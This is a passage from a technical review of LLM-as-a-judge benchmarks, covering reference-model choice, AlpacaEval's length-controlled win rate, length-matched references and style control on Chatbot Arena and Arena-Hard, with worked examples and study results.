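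| Swiss-style matching (Xu and colleagues) | 75 | 5 |
| All pairs | 231 | 22 |

Developers have mostly kept the first design and replaced the reference. The early benchmark that Chiang and colleagues describe compared every model with a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 350 prompts. Arena-Hard started with a stronger reference, and its second version switched to even stronger ones.

A stronger reference spreads the scores out again. Suppose the new reference wins 90% of its comparisons with the old one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two models that score 95% and 97% against the old reference should score about 68% and 78% against the new one, so a two-point gap becomes ten points. The judge also gives the two models different verdicts on more of the prompts.

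Replacing the reference relieves saturation only temporarily, because models keep improving while the reference stays the same. The high creative-writing scores on Arena-Hard v2.0 already show this. Choosing the strongest available model would postpone the next replacement, but with o3 as the reference, almost every model loses and the benchmark separates today's models poorly. A reference somewhat above the middle of the pool may be a reasonable compromise, though neither study tested how long such a reference stays useful.

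Replacing the reference also means that new scores can't be compared directly with older ones. In the example above, the same model scores 97% against one reference and 78% against the other. Converting one score into the other requires a good estimate of the gap between the two references. It also assumes that each model has a single strength, which the direct comparisons between Xwin-LM's models and GPT-4 contradicted. Developers also tend to change the judge or the prompts at the same time, as they did with AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2.0. Lushtaku and colleagues support both versions of Arena-Hard in their software, so new results may come from either, and an "Arena-Hard score" is almost impossible to interpret without a version number.

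The reliable way to restore the link between old and new scores is to evaluate the old models again. If the prompts are the same and the old answers are still available, this takes one matchup per model, which costs about $440 for 22 models at Arena-Hard's earlier price of $20 each. If the prompts are new, the old models must also write new answers, which is impossible once a company has withdrawn them.

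Using several references at once makes the ranking depend less on any one of them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues added randomly chosen references one at a time and found that agreement with the all-pairs ranking rose and varied less. But agreement averaged 0.92 with a single random reference, compared with 0.82 with o3, so avoiding the strongest model brings much of the benefit without adding references. Raju, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge*, suggest two reasons why Arena could separate all pairs of their ten models, while their own benchmark, with GPT-4o as its only reference, separated 84%. Arena uses varied opponents, and it has more comparisons. Their data can't show how much each of these contributes.

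When the number of comparisons is limited, adding prompts may help more than adding opponents. Gao and colleagues held the total number of comparisons fixed and found that agreement with Arena fell as they used more comparisons per prompt and therefore fewer prompts. In the same study, comparing each model with a single reference (GPT-4-0314) worked about as well as comparing all pairs when the judge was strong. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge on Arena-Hard's prompts, the rankings had a correlation with Arena's of 0.928 using the single reference and 0.938 using all pairs.

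Someone who only wants to know which of two models is better doesn't need a reference. Comparing them directly takes one matchup instead of two, every decisive verdict bears on the question, and the result doesn't depend on assuming that preferences are transitive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend this wherever there is a natural opponent, such as the existing training method that a new one is meant to improve on. With three models, comparing all pairs takes three matchups, the same number as comparing each model with an outside reference. However, a direct matchup still needs about 617 decisive verdicts to detect a 55–45 preference, and it doesn't show how the two models rank against others.

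To rank a full leaderboard, Xu and colleagues propose comparing every pair of models in a round-robin tournament and then fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. They compared the resulting ranking of 20 models with Arena's. The Spearman correlation with Arena, which compares the models' rank positions, was 96.4% for the round-robin and 95.0% for AlpacaEval's length-controlled ranking, which uses a single reference. Kendall's τ was 86.3% rather than 82.1%, meaning that 13 of the 190 model pairs were ordered differently from Arena instead of 17. Part of this small gain may come from more careful judging, because the researchers queried the judge four times per comparison (twice in each order), while AlpacaEval queries it once.

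To save matchups, the method borrows from the Swiss system used in chess, which pairs players with similar results. It first matches a new model against a randomly chosen opponent. After each matchup, it re-estimates the new model's strength and picks the remaining opponent closest in strength. Among M ranked models this takes about log₂ M matchups, so a new entrant to a leaderboard of 200 would need about eight instead of 200. The resulting rankings agreed with Arena's almost as well as those from the full round-robin did.

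Others have had similar results with similar designs. *PsychePass* (2026), which evaluates language models as therapists, found that four Swiss rounds gave nearly the same ranking as a full tournament at about half the cost. *Auto-Arena* (2024) ranked nine models with four opponents each instead of eight. *Decentralized Arena* first estimates each new model's rank roughly, then refines it. All of these designs produce scores that are harder to interpret than a win rate, because a Bradley–Terry strength depends on the whole pool of opponents and can shift when a new model joins.

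High correlations are also weak evidence that a setup can rank close competitors correctly. The 20 models that Xu and colleagues used ranged from 5.8% to 57.5% on AlpacaEval, and with a range that wide, most pairs are easy to order. When Gao and colleagues kept only pairs of models within about 40 Arena points of each other, the Kendall correlation of one otherwise good setup, which used GPT-4o as the judge, dropped by 25 percentage points.

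The round-robin also improved the ranking much less than adjusting for answer length did. On raw win rates, AlpacaEval's single reference put 35 of the 190 pairs in the wrong order, and the round-robin put 30. Controlling for length while keeping the single reference reduced the number to 17. The Arena ranking used for comparison was itself adjusted for style, which probably favours length control, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the judge's bias towards long answers distorted this leaderboard more than the choice of reference did.

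## What does length control correct, and what does it leave?

AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference's. Dubois and colleagues predict it with a regression because those equally long answers don't exist.

### How the regression works

The regression predicts the judge's preference on each prompt from the model, the difference in length and the prompt itself. Since AlpacaEval compares every model with the same reference, the formula simplifies to

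log-odds of winning on prompt x = θ + φ · tanh(d_x) + ψ · γ_x.

The model term θ is the model's advantage over the reference on a typical prompt when the two answers are equally long.

In the length term, d_x is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the reference's, divided by the standard deviation of these differences over all prompts. The term applies tanh to d_x, which keeps the result between −1 and 1, so length can never shift the log-odds by more than the coefficient φ. The result is 0 when the lengths are equal, 0.76 when the model's answer is one standard deviation longer, and 0.96 when it is two standard deviations longer. Any further length barely changes the prediction.

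The last term allows for differences between prompts. γ_x measures how well models in general do against the reference on prompt x, and ψ measures how closely this model follows that pattern. The term makes the other estimates more precise by explaining some of the variation that would otherwise look like chance.

Dubois and colleagues fit the formula in two rounds. They first fit one regression to all the models on the leaderboard, with ψ fixed at 1, and keep only the 805 values of γ. They then estimate each model's θ, φ and ψ separately, from its own 805 verdicts. Adding a new model therefore leaves the older scores unchanged. Each model also has its own length coefficient, even though the judge is the same for all of them.

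The final step is to drop the length term, as if every d were 0, and average the predictions:

length-controlled win rate = 100% × average over prompts of 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + ψγ_x)).

Like the raw win rate, this score is symmetric between the model and the reference, so a model still scores 50% against itself.

For example, suppose a model has θ = 0.8 and φ = 0.6. On typical prompts where its answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference's, the length term is 0.6 × 0.76, or 0.46, so the log-odds are 1.26 and the model wins about 78% of the time. Without the length term, the log-odds are 0.8 and the win rate is 69%, so length accounts for 9 percentage points.

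If the model's θ is 3.0 instead and everything else stays the same, it wins about 97% of the time, or 95% without the length term. The length effect is worth about 79 Elo points in both cases, but here it adds less than 2 percentage points. A small correction near the ceiling therefore doesn't show that length matters little there. Two models that are equally good at equal length could score 95% and 97% just because one writes more, and on a crowded leaderboard that difference is enough to change several ranks.

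### What it achieved in 2024

Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking with Chatbot Arena's on the 38 models that appeared in both. Length control raised the Spearman correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, the highest of any automatic benchmark they knew of. A bootstrap comparison of the two correlations gave a p-value of 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold, so this result alone is only suggestive. In a later comparison, Xu and colleagues found that length control halved the number of wrongly ordered pairs, which also suggests that it improves the ranking.

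The adjustment substantially changed some models' scores and rankings. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against 2,049 for the reference, GPT-4 Turbo, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A Snorkel model that picked the best of 16 candidate answers, and averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. Proprietary models generally gained, and the largest losses were among open models trained on preferences. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers of open models having exploited the judge's preference for longer answers, perhaps unintentionally.

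They also tested whether asking for longer answers could raise a score. They had six models answer the prompts with an added instruction, either to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information or to give as much detail as possible. The last two columns of the table show how many times higher the odds of winning were with the request for detail than with the request for brevity.

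| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Length-controlled, concise to detailed | Odds ratio, raw | Odds ratio, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% | 3.2 | 2.0 |
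| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% to 2.9% | 4.5% to 6.8% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The correction removed most of the effect for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. The June 2023 GPT-4's score still moved by 12 percentage points, compared with 14 before the correction, and Claude 2.1's by 12, compared with 15. The reduction is larger when measured in odds, because the controlled scores are higher. In 2024, a developer could still gain a good deal on the controlled leaderboard by asking its model for more detail.

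The remaining difference may reflect a real difference in quality, since a model instructed to be brief may leave out something useful that a model instructed to be detailed would include. But the regression may also have underestimated the effect of length. It estimates φ from how verdicts vary with answer length across prompts, and that relationship may not hold when an instruction makes all the answers longer.

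### Length as a carrier of content

Because length is a mediator, Dubois and colleagues want to remove the part of a model's effect that passes through length and keep the rest. In causal inference, the remaining effect is called a controlled direct effect, meaning the effect when the mediator is held at a chosen value, here equal length.

A regression can estimate such an effect only if its formula includes everything important that influences both the length of an answer and the verdict. Content influences both but isn't in the formula. Suppose half of a benchmark's prompts ask for code, and a model answers them at length with working programs and wins 95% of the time. On the other half, its answers are as long as the reference answers and it wins 80%. Its raw win rate is 87.5%. Without a prompt term, the regression attributes the whole difference between the halves to length, so the controlled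 win rate is 80% and the working programs add nothing to it. The prompt term helps if other models show the same pattern, since γ would then be higher for the code prompts, but it can't help with a strength that only this model has.

Several studies indicate that longer answers often do have more content. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of judges' preference for their own answers, found that judges gave longer answers higher scores, but that this association practically vanished once the regression included human ratings of the same answers. People had also rated the longer answers higher, though they too can overvalue length, so this doesn't prove that the longer answers were better. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025) reports that earlier corrections for length had made reward models (the scoring models that developers use in training) less accurate because they ignored the legitimate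 part of length's influence. It proposes a correction that depends on the prompt, since some questions call for longer answers than others.

AlpacaEval's regression uses a single length coefficient for all of a model's answers, so a correction that is right on average can still penalize useful detail too much, or padding too little, on particular prompts. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a related problem with reward models. A correction that removed the correlation between length and reward across a pooled set of prompts still left or overcorrected it among candidate answers to a single prompt. The paper treats length-controlled win rates as useful for comparing systems on a leaderboard, but not for choosing the best of several answers to one prompt.

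Dubois and colleagues define their number as what the judge would prefer if the lengths were equal, not as a pure measure of quality, and they list the wish to compare models on those terms as a simplifying assumption. This is a good reply to the complaint that users may like long answers, because a measure of preference at equal length isn't meant to include that. It is a weaker reply to the example with the programs, because the model's advantage on code might well survive if both answers were equally long, and the regression would then get the counterfactual itself wrong. The counterfactual is also a little vague, because a long answer can be shortened in many ways, and the effect on quality depends on whether the cut removes repetition or, say, the last step of a proof.

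### When the estimate rests on few comparisons

To predict the win rate at equal length, the regression needs some prompts where the two answers are close in length. A model that nearly always writes much more than the reference provides few of these. Suppose all its answers are at least two standard deviations longer. Then tanh(d) is always between 0.96 and 1, so the length term is almost constant and the verdicts determine little more than the sum θ + φ. If that sum is 3.5, the raw win rate is about 97%. The data then fit both a θ of 3.5 with no length effect and a θ of 2.5 with a φ of 1.0, but the controlled win rate is 97% in the first case and 92% in the second.

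The verdicts then can't decide between the two, so AlpacaEval relies on regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients that pulls them towards zero. Dubois and colleagues added a weak penalty on φ, the length coefficient, so that the fit attributes as much as it can to the model term before using length. They wanted to stop developers from cutting a model's answers to a few characters wherever they were worse than the reference's, while leaving alone good answers close to the reference's length. Short answers would then always lose, the regression would attribute those losses to length, and the predicted win rate at equal length would be very high.

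They tried this on truncated GPT-4 answers, which had a raw win rate of 3.7%. Length control raised that to 25.9% without the extra penalty and to 12.2% with it, so the penalty removed more than half of the undeserved gain. The penalty made no noticeable difference to ordinary models on the leaderboard, which is reassuring for the conditions of 2024. However, the best length-controlled score at that time was 50%, so the test included no models near the ceiling.

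A model that wins 95% of 805 comparisons loses only about 40, which leaves few losses for estimating whether its shorter answers lose more often. If the length differences follow a bell curve around zero, the standard error of the length effect φ is about 0.26, compared with 0.11 for a model that wins half the time. An estimate of 0.6 would then have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.1, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate.

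The uncertainty in φ also passes into the controlled score. For a model whose answers are on average one standard deviation longer than the reference's, the standard error of θ is about one and a half times that of the uncontrolled strength, or about 42 Elo points instead of 28 at a win rate of 95%. These calculations count only wins and losses and leave out the prompt term and the penalty. AlpacaEval uses probabilities, which contain somewhat more information. The penalty also affects the estimate more near the ceiling, because the verdicts there provide less evidence. Length control can therefore remove a bias near the ceiling, but it makes an already imprecise estimate less precise.

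### Matching lengths instead

The alternative is to compare answers that are actually similar in length. Dubois and colleagues considered a simple version that splits the prompts by whether the model's answer is longer or shorter than the reference's, then averages the two groups' win rates. They also tried dividing the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference.

| Method | Correlation with Arena | Relative spread across verbosity instructions | Points gained by truncating bad answers |
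|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Divided by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Average of longer and shorter groups | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The grouped average does poorly in the last column because a group with only a handful of prompts can still count for half of the score. Dividing by a function of length is less affected by truncation than the regression is, but a score of 50% no longer means that the model equals the reference.

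Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, went further and wrote new reference answers. They treat a judge's preference as having two components, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency, lack of toxicity and other properties that don't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in an answer. It grows with length, and they measure it with a form of entropy.

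*Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (2024), the first version of the paper, reports a separate test of each component. GPT-4 Turbo answered the AlpacaEval prompts under different instructions, and then judged those answers against its ordinary ones. Illogical answers of ordinary length won 3.5% of comparisons, and answers full of broad, unrelated detail won 11.9%. Repeating the ordinary answer three times tripled the length but won only 12.7%. When the instructions changed the amount of information, concise answers won 16.0% and detailed ones 65.8%.

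This judge rejected obvious padding and rewarded additional material, so it didn't simply prefer more words. The experiments show that both components matter, but not how they combine. The first version of the paper multiplies them and the later one adds them, both based on the same experiments.

To build the AdapAlpaca benchmark, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo answer every prompt at five lengths: up to 200 words, 200 to 400, and so on up to 1,000. The judge compares a model's answer with GPT-4 Turbo's reference answer from the same range. The five sets of reference answers also show how AlpacaEval scores one model at different lengths.

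| Requested length | Average words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 words | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 words | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 words | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 words | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 words | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

Length control narrows the spread of the first four scores from about 50 points in the raw win rates to about 11. The last row looks strange, because the judge prefers the 913-word answers on two thirds of the prompts, yet their controlled score is lower than that of the 146-word answers. The long answers may really contain worse writing, stretched to fill the space, and Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent. But the reference's answers average 364 words, so the lengths can't have been equal on many prompts, and the estimate probably depends heavily on the shape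 of the fitted curve.

The researchers then asked 25 people from the technology industry, all familiar with language models, to judge the same comparisons. Five people judged each group of about 100 prompts. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's win rates under three instructions, first against AlpacaEval's usual reference and then against references of matched length.

| Instruction | People, usual reference | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
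|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

(The first version of the paper has the matched results of the last two rows the other way round.)

Hu and colleagues point out that the length-controlled scores differ from people's preferences by up to 24 points, while the matched scores differ by about one point. The first comparison is unfair to length control, because the controlled score is a prediction for answers of equal length, and people saw answers of unequal length. Compared with people's verdicts on matched references, which is the proper comparison, the controlled scores for GPT-4 Turbo are off by 6, 2 and 10 points.

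The regression put the instructed answers at 49.4%, practically a draw with the ordinary answers, which would mean that the instruction to be detailed, relevant and logical added only length. But people still preferred the instructed answers when the references were about as long, 58.9% of the time, or 56.0% if the first version of the paper is right. In this case, the 10-point error seems to arise because length control removed some real quality along with the length.

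For concise answers, the error goes in the other direction and can be much larger. Llama 3 70B's concise answers had a length-controlled win rate of 25.7%, but people preferred them to matched references only 7.2% of the time. For Qwen1.5 72B, the figures were 31.0% and 8.6%. Part of this gap may come from imperfect matching. The shortest length range covers 0 to 200 words and its references average 146, so a 40-word answer is still compared with references that are, on average, more than three times as long. Even so, errors of around 20 points make it hard to trust the length-controlled score of a model whose answers are much shorter than the reference.

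Matching also helps separate the effect of training from the effect of length. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and tends to make the model's answers longer. In three sizes of the open model Tülu 2, DPO raised the average answer from around 190 words to around 275. The largest model's win rate rose by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 points with length-matched references. Because the starting win rates differ, log-odds are a better scale for comparing these gains. On that scale, matching removes about a third of the gain for the largest model and nearly half for the two smaller ones, so more than half of the improvement remains when answers are compared at similar length.

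AdapAlpaca requires five sets of references, and a reference that must fill 900 words on a simple question may be unnaturally weak. A model's answers are also compared with different references depending on their length, so its score no longer refers to one fixed standard. Matching length doesn't remove the ceiling effect either, because models that beat the references at every length will still cluster near 100%.

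### Length control with newer judges

The experiments described so far used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and a later judge may treat length differently. *Judging the Judges* tested five models as judges on 50 pairs of answers, in which one answer was padded to nearly three times the length of the other without adding facts. The score is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share on which it chose the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) favoured the padded answer, while GPT-4o (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) slightly favoured the shorter one. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same answer cut off at about 40% of its length. All five models chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

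A regression can accommodate this because φ can be negative, but only if someone refits it for each judge. With a judge that dislikes padding, length control would raise the scores of wordy models instead of lowering them.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no length effect. They had 21 judges, including models released in early 2026, decide 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. This is surprisingly low, because longer answers are sometimes better and a good judge should prefer them when they are. All the judges had the same instructions, so the result may not hold under others. A correlation across many different prompts can also hide a length preference that appears when comparing answers to the same prompt.

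*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers and conversations, reports a very different result. Among answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, doubling the length was associated with a rank 1.3 places better. In simulated conversations, the difference was 1.7 to 3 places, depending on the conversation's length. Some of this difference may reflect useful medical detail, but it is hard to conclude from the two studies together that recent judges have stopped responding to length.

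The effect of length control varies just as widely. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) reports raw and controlled win rates within one or two points of each other, presumably because the source text largely fixes how long a translation can be. The paper treats about 400 prompts per comparison as necessary for the regression and uses raw win rates where it has fewer. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) compares several training methods for a small Qwen3 model on Arena-Hard v2.0, and adds relative length to the Bradley–Terry fit. With this control, the proposed method's score on the hard prompts fell from 20.4 to 17.3, while its closest rival scored 16.9.

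In *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), researchers suppressed patterns inside Google's Gemma model that are associated with empathy, and GPT-4o rated its answers 0.40 points lower on one kind of empathy. When they held length and prompt fixed, the drop was only 0.13 points and no longer statistically significant. A separate classifier that didn't reward length still registered a drop, so the intervention probably did have an effect, and GPT-4o's ratings exaggerated it. The researchers treat length as a mediator and note that the adjustment can't rule out other changes that the intervention caused.

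In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) applied two kinds of length control to the same AlpacaEval comparisons, using three recent judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). The first kept only the prompts on which the model's answer was within 25% of the reference's length. The second fitted a logistic regression for each model and predicted the result at equal length, much as Dubois and colleagues do. Surprisingly, all three judges ranked Qwen3-Next-80B above the larger Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-Next-80B also wrote longer answers, but the ranking held after either correction.

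On raw win rates, all three judges placed Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter. After length control, the order depended on the judge and the method, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both preferred Claude Opus 4.5 on the prompts where answers had similar lengths. Length matching and regression can also produce different orders with the same judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 placed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite above Gemini 2.5 Flash on the length-matched prompts, but the regression gave win rates of 86.3% for Flash and 85.4% for Flash-Lite. When win rates are this high, a gap of less than one point can easily depend on how one corrects for length.

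Matching on existing answers also fails when too few of them have similar lengths. *MeditronFO* (2026) uses 516 questions to compare each of its clinical models with the model it was trained from. For a version of Apertus-8B, the win rate was 75.3% on all questions and 59.5% on those where the two answers had similar lengths, so much of its apparent improvement was associated with longer answers. For a version of EuroLLM-22B, the win rate fell from 59.0% to 45.5%, below the 50% that would indicate no difference. But for four of the models, only 6 to 50 of the 516 questions had answers of similar length. With six comparisons, a model with a true win rate of 95% would most likely have no losses.

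## Which style and formatting effects remain?

Answers can differ in formatting as well as length. Language models add headers, bold text and bulleted lists, usually in Markdown, a plain-text notation that chat websites display as formatting. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control, an adjustment for both length and formatting on Chatbot Arena, where people vote. LMSYS used it to explain why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low.

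### How style control works

Style control adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds of A beating B = s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

As before, s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models. The z's are the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists, and each γ measures how much the corresponding difference affects the vote. One regression estimates the strengths and the four γ's together. The leaderboard then ranks models by strength alone, as if every z were 0.

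For a feature with the values f_A and f_B, the difference starts out as

(f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B).

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02. AlpacaEval's length term would treat both 20-token gaps alike. The ratio works less well for formatting counts, because one bold word against none gives 1, the same as thirty against none. LMSYS then normalises each difference to make the coefficients comparable. With the usual normalisation, one unit of z is one standard deviation.

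| Terms in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer has 28% higher odds of winning the vote. Between two equally strong models, that raises its chance from 50% to 56%, a gain of about 43 Elo points. An increase of one standard deviation in lists, headers or bold text adds only 3 to 5 points.

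The formatting coefficients add up to nearly three times as much when the regression leaves out length. Long answers tend to contain more formatting, so the coefficients then include part of the effect of length. Leaving out other features can also distort the coefficients, so a small coefficient for headers doesn't prove that headers hardly matter.

The ranking changed considerably (several models can share a rank):

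| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, while GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to 11th and Grok-2 mini from fifth to 13th. The two small models' high rankings were therefore partly associated with how their answers looked.

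Like length control, style control can take away credit for good content. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

Arena has also added terms as its site has changed. In March 2026, it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the earlier replies in the conversation. In May, Arena added a term for each effect.

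### Arena-Hard with style control

Li and colleagues added the same kind of terms to Arena-Hard, but measured headers, bold text and lists per token rather than as raw counts. Because the verdicts come from an AI judge, the γ's here describe that judge's stylistic preferences. According to Yorke, the official configuration of Arena-Hard v2.0 includes style control.

All models share one set of γ's, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model. Since every model has its own strength parameter and faces the same reference, the γ's must be estimated from differences among answers by the same model. If models tend to win more on the prompts where they use more lists than usual, the coefficient for lists is positive. The regression then applies that coefficient to a different comparison, between models that use more lists on every prompt and models that use fewer.

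Arena-Hard's ranking of 20 models had a Spearman correlation of 98.6% with Chatbot Arena's ranking on hard prompts when both controlled for style, and 96.7% when neither did. When only Chatbot Arena's ranking controlled for style, the correlation was 94.9%, but using this mismatched comparison as the baseline overstates the improvement. Style control also reduced the Pearson correlation between a model's score and the average length of its answers from 0.36 to 0.19.

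Li and colleagues then tried to raise scores through style alone. They gave three models a one-line instruction to explain things in as much detail as possible, use as much Markdown as possible, never use Markdown, or be chatty. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers. Each cell shows the score without style control, then with it.

| Instruction | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
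| None | 78.6 → 75.5 | 44.5 → 41.7 | 23.1 → 33.2 |
| More detail | 80.0 → 71.2 | 53.5 → 39.8 | 25.6 → 28.9 |
| More Markdown | 74.5 → 69.3 | 44.9 → 34.9 | 22.0 → 27.9 |
| No Markdown | 61.7 → 62.5 | 37.5 → 39.9 | 18.0 → 30.4 |
| Chatty | 68.2 → 61.5 | 44.3 → 39.5 | 17.1 → 27.3 |

Asking for detail raised all three models' raw scores, including Llama's by 9 points. After style control, none of the instructions improved any model's score. Style control itself raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by about 10 points, because its answers averaged 323 tokens, compared with 423 for the reference.

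Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the controlled scores by manipulating length or Markdown. The experiment supports this for four blunt instructions, but a developer who trains a model against the judge has many more options. It is also a little suspicious that every model scored highest without any of these instructions. The instructions may have made the answers worse, since "as much markdown as possible" is bad advice for most questions. Or the control may remove credit for useful detail as well as padding. Human ratings of the same answers could show which explanation is right, but the experiment had none.

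More Markdown didn't reliably help even before style control. It lowered Gemini's score by 4 points and barely changed Llama's. Banning Markdown lowered all three models' scores. Gemini scored 17 points below its usual level before style control and 13 below after it, so the four features that style control counts explain only a small part of the loss. One possible reason for the rest is that Gemini also stopped putting its programs in code blocks, which are part of Markdown but not one of the four features. This could matter on Arena-Hard because most of its prompts are technical.

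The control doesn't remove the effect of a chatty tone. Chatty answers lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 6 points with or without the control, and Gemini's by 10 points without it and 14 with it. The judge penalised friendliness here, at least on technical questions, though friendly remarks may also have replaced useful content.

### What the four terms miss

The regression also has no terms for confident tone, emojis, citations or the impression that an answer covers everything. According to the introduction to *ValueBlindBench* (2026), a study of AI-judged investment advice, earlier research shows that judges reward confident phrasing and text that mimics the scoring criteria, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

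In the best-known experiment on such features, *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) changed Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge rated each pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. The models evaluated were mainly variants of the small open model Llama 3 8B, along with some GPT models and one very weak older model. Averaged over four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the correlation with the overall score across models was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

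The researchers also altered the highest-scoring model's answers in four ways and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. For three of the changes, GPT-4o mini rewrote the answers, with instructions to leave the facts alone. Repetitive, bland wording lowered the model's score by 8%, extreme brevity by 63%, and an obnoxious, sarcastic tone by 96%. For the fourth, the researchers edited the answers by hand to make one important fact in each of them wrong, which lowered the score by only 13%.

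The judge clearly penalized factual errors too little. But the sizes of these losses aren't comparable, because sarcasm ran through the whole answer while the error affected a single statement. Many people would also reject an obnoxious answer. The correlation of 0.999 doesn't show that style decided the verdicts, because the same judge gave all six scores in one response, and a good overall impression could have raised all of them, including the style score.

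A follow-up supports this doubt. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, again had judges rate Arena-Hard answers on the five criteria and then give an overall verdict. They used regression to measure how much of the variation in the overall verdicts the five ratings could explain. If a judge followed its criteria, most of the variation should be explicable, but a good deal was not:

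| Judge | Unexplained, with reasoning | Unexplained, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | – | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 45% |
| QwQ-32B | 52% | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 71% | 87–91% |

Most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93, so the judges hardly distinguished style from correctness or completeness. "Style" in the earlier study may therefore have mostly measured the judge's general impression.

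After the conversion to Bradley–Terry strengths, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides the uncertainty in the verdicts. This criticism is partly unfair, because averaging over 500 prompts is supposed to remove random variation. But the averaging also means that a near-perfect correlation between models' average scores reveals very little about what decided individual verdicts.

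Yorke found a case in which the judge, GPT-4.1, preferred a demonstrably wrong answer. One of Arena-Hard's programming prompts includes three worked examples, so Yorke could test both submitted programs on them. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three, and o3-mini's passed them all. With the standard instructions, GPT-4.1 still declared the failing program the decisive winner. When instructed to put accuracy first, it preferred the working one, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A repeat of the standard setup three months later reversed the verdict, so chance may also have played a part.

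On three other prompts, both answers passed Yorke's checks and differed mainly in presentation. The judge still picked a winner in some setups, but not always the same one. When two strong models both answer correctly, the judge may have little except presentation to compare.

### Do people share the judge's taste?

A judge that prefers well-formatted answers predicts people's votes correctly if they share that preference. If they don't, the judge rates some models higher than people would. The win rate looks the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires human votes.

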